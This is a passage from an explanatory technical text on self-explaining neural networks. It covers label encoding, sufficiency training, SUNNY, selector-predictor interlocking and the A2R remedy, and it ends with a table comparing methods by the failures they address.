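With both error rates at 5%, this is 95%. The violet node fails because every negative graph contains it, so Morgana can always select it and ε₂ is 100%.

This bound applies to the convincing features as a group, and a single feature can be much less informative. Suppose there are 100 positive graphs, each with its own convincing feature, and 100 negative graphs, one of which contains all 100 features. Morgana succeeds in only 1% of negative graphs. Yet each feature occurs in one positive and one negative graph, so on its own it predicts the class no better than chance. A bound on individual features therefore requires a limit on how strongly they cluster in graphs of the wrong class. It also requires Morgana to search well, since a low error rate could also result from a poor search.

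### Training for sufficiency

The methods described so far are meant to make the selected content informative. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* instead trains a network to output a set of features along with its prediction, and to keep that prediction when the other features change. A second pass keeps the selected features and replaces the others with a fixed value, random values or values chosen to change the prediction. The loss penalises both a changed prediction and a large set of selected features.

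The effect on label encoding depends on what replaces the complement. Using a fixed value is similar to deleting the complement, and a code can survive that just as it survives self-consistency training. Random replacements make the training objective harder to meet. If the violet node stays and the numbers of red and blue nodes vary at random, a network that compares these numbers will often change its answer. It must then include more of the coloured nodes in its explanation or have a higher loss. But if the altered graphs look different from ordinary ones, the network could still learn to recognise them and use the code only on those graphs.

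This training encourages sufficiency but does not guarantee it for a particular input, because the loss is an average over only the alterations tried during training. The same paper proves that checking every alteration is computationally hard. The additional passes also increase the compute needed for each training step.

SUNNY (Deng and Shen, 2024) applies the idea to two-stage GNNs. To make explanations both sufficient and necessary, it alters explanation subgraphs during training and uses a contrastive loss, which pulls some pairs of graph vectors together and pushes others apart. Training for necessity does not prevent label encoding, for the same reason that necessity tests don't detect it. Azzolin and colleagues note that SUNNY, like DIR, keeps a fixed share of the nodes, so their anchor-set theorem does not cover either method. DIR still produced degenerate explanations.

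### When selector and predictor lock each other in

Joint training can also produce poor explanations without any code. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, describe a text with two sentences, of which the first is better evidence. If the selector starts out choosing the second, the predictor trains only on second sentences. It then does badly when it receives a first sentence, so the selector has no incentive to switch. Their example gives the following losses:

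| | Predictor trained on sentence 1 | Predictor trained on sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

A model with a loss of 2 is stuck, even though the best possible loss is 1, because changing only the selector raises the loss to 10 and changing only the predictor raises it to 20. Yu and colleagues call this interlocking.

They prove that it follows from the shape of the loss. For a fixed predictor, the average loss changes linearly as the selector picks sentence 1 more often. Each predictor gives a different line, and training moves toward the lowest line at each point. The minimum of these lines forms a concave curve, which can rise in the middle and have a low point at each end. If always picking sentence 2 gives a loss of 0.5 and always picking sentence 1 gives 0.3, an even mixture must have a loss of at least 0.4, and it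 may be above 0.5. Gradient descent that starts close to always picking sentence 2 may then stay there.

Better optimisation can help with interlocking, because an interlocked model has a higher loss than necessary. But it can make label encoding more likely, since a model that encodes the label may already have the lowest possible loss.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that reads the whole text, using the selector's scores as soft weights. The same scores determine the hard selection that the ordinary predictor reads. Because every sentence gets some weight, the second predictor can learn that sentence 1 is useful even while the selector favours sentence 2. The loss also penalises disagreement between the two predictions. A2R keeps only the ordinary predictor after training, so the soft weights don't let text outside the selection affect the final prediction.

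To provoke interlocking, the researchers first trained the predictor only on the opening sentences of beer reviews, which usually describe appearance, and then trained the full model to predict aroma or palate ratings. In another test, they added a comma or full stop to the opening sentence, choosing the mark that matched the label 80% of the time. The table gives the overlap with human annotations (F1), followed by how often the model selected the opening sentence.

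| Test | Ordinary method | A2R |
|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 20 epochs on opening sentences | 11.0%, 80.5% | 46.3%, 41.5% |
| Palate, 20 epochs on opening sentences | 0.6%, 100.0% | 0.6%, 97.0% |
| Aroma, added punctuation | 3.4%, 99.9% | 53.2%, 29.8% |
| Palate, added punctuation | 0.6%, 100.0% | 43.5%, 29.6% |

A2R succeeded in three of the four cases. In the fourth, a version trained without the disagreement penalty also failed, so Yu and colleagues suspected that the pretrained predictor's gradients had become too small. Failure was hard to detect from accuracy. On aroma with added punctuation, the ordinary method almost always selected the wrong sentence, yet its accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 85.8% for A2R.

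The gains were smaller on unmodified reviews. F1 rose from 51% to 58% for palate and from 66% to 70% for aroma, but stayed at 73% for appearance, where Yu and colleagues had seen no severe interlocking. All these tests used text. A2R's loss does not penalise label encoding, so A2R should not be expected to prevent it. REAL-X, by contrast, should also reduce interlocking, because training on random subsets exposes its predictor to both sentences.

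### Methods and the failures they address

| Method | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement predictor | Evidence left outside the explanation | The choice can reveal an omitted switch feature | Text |
| REAL-X | A code that the predictor learns from the selector | The selector can exploit default guesses or omit a switch feature | Tables and images |
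| SUWR | Any leak through the choice of features | The first choice is blind, and graphs have no fixed node order | Tables and images |
| CAR | Codes made of words common to all labels | The proof ignores context | Text |
| Merlin-Arthur classifiers | Codes made of features common to all labels | Morgana may be too weak, or features may cluster | Images and tables |
| Sufficient-reason training | Predictions that change with the complement | The network may recognise altered inputs | Images and text |
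| SUNNY | Explanations that are insufficient or unnecessary | A fixed share of nodes can still contain a code | Graphs |
| A2R | Interlocking | Label encoding | Text |
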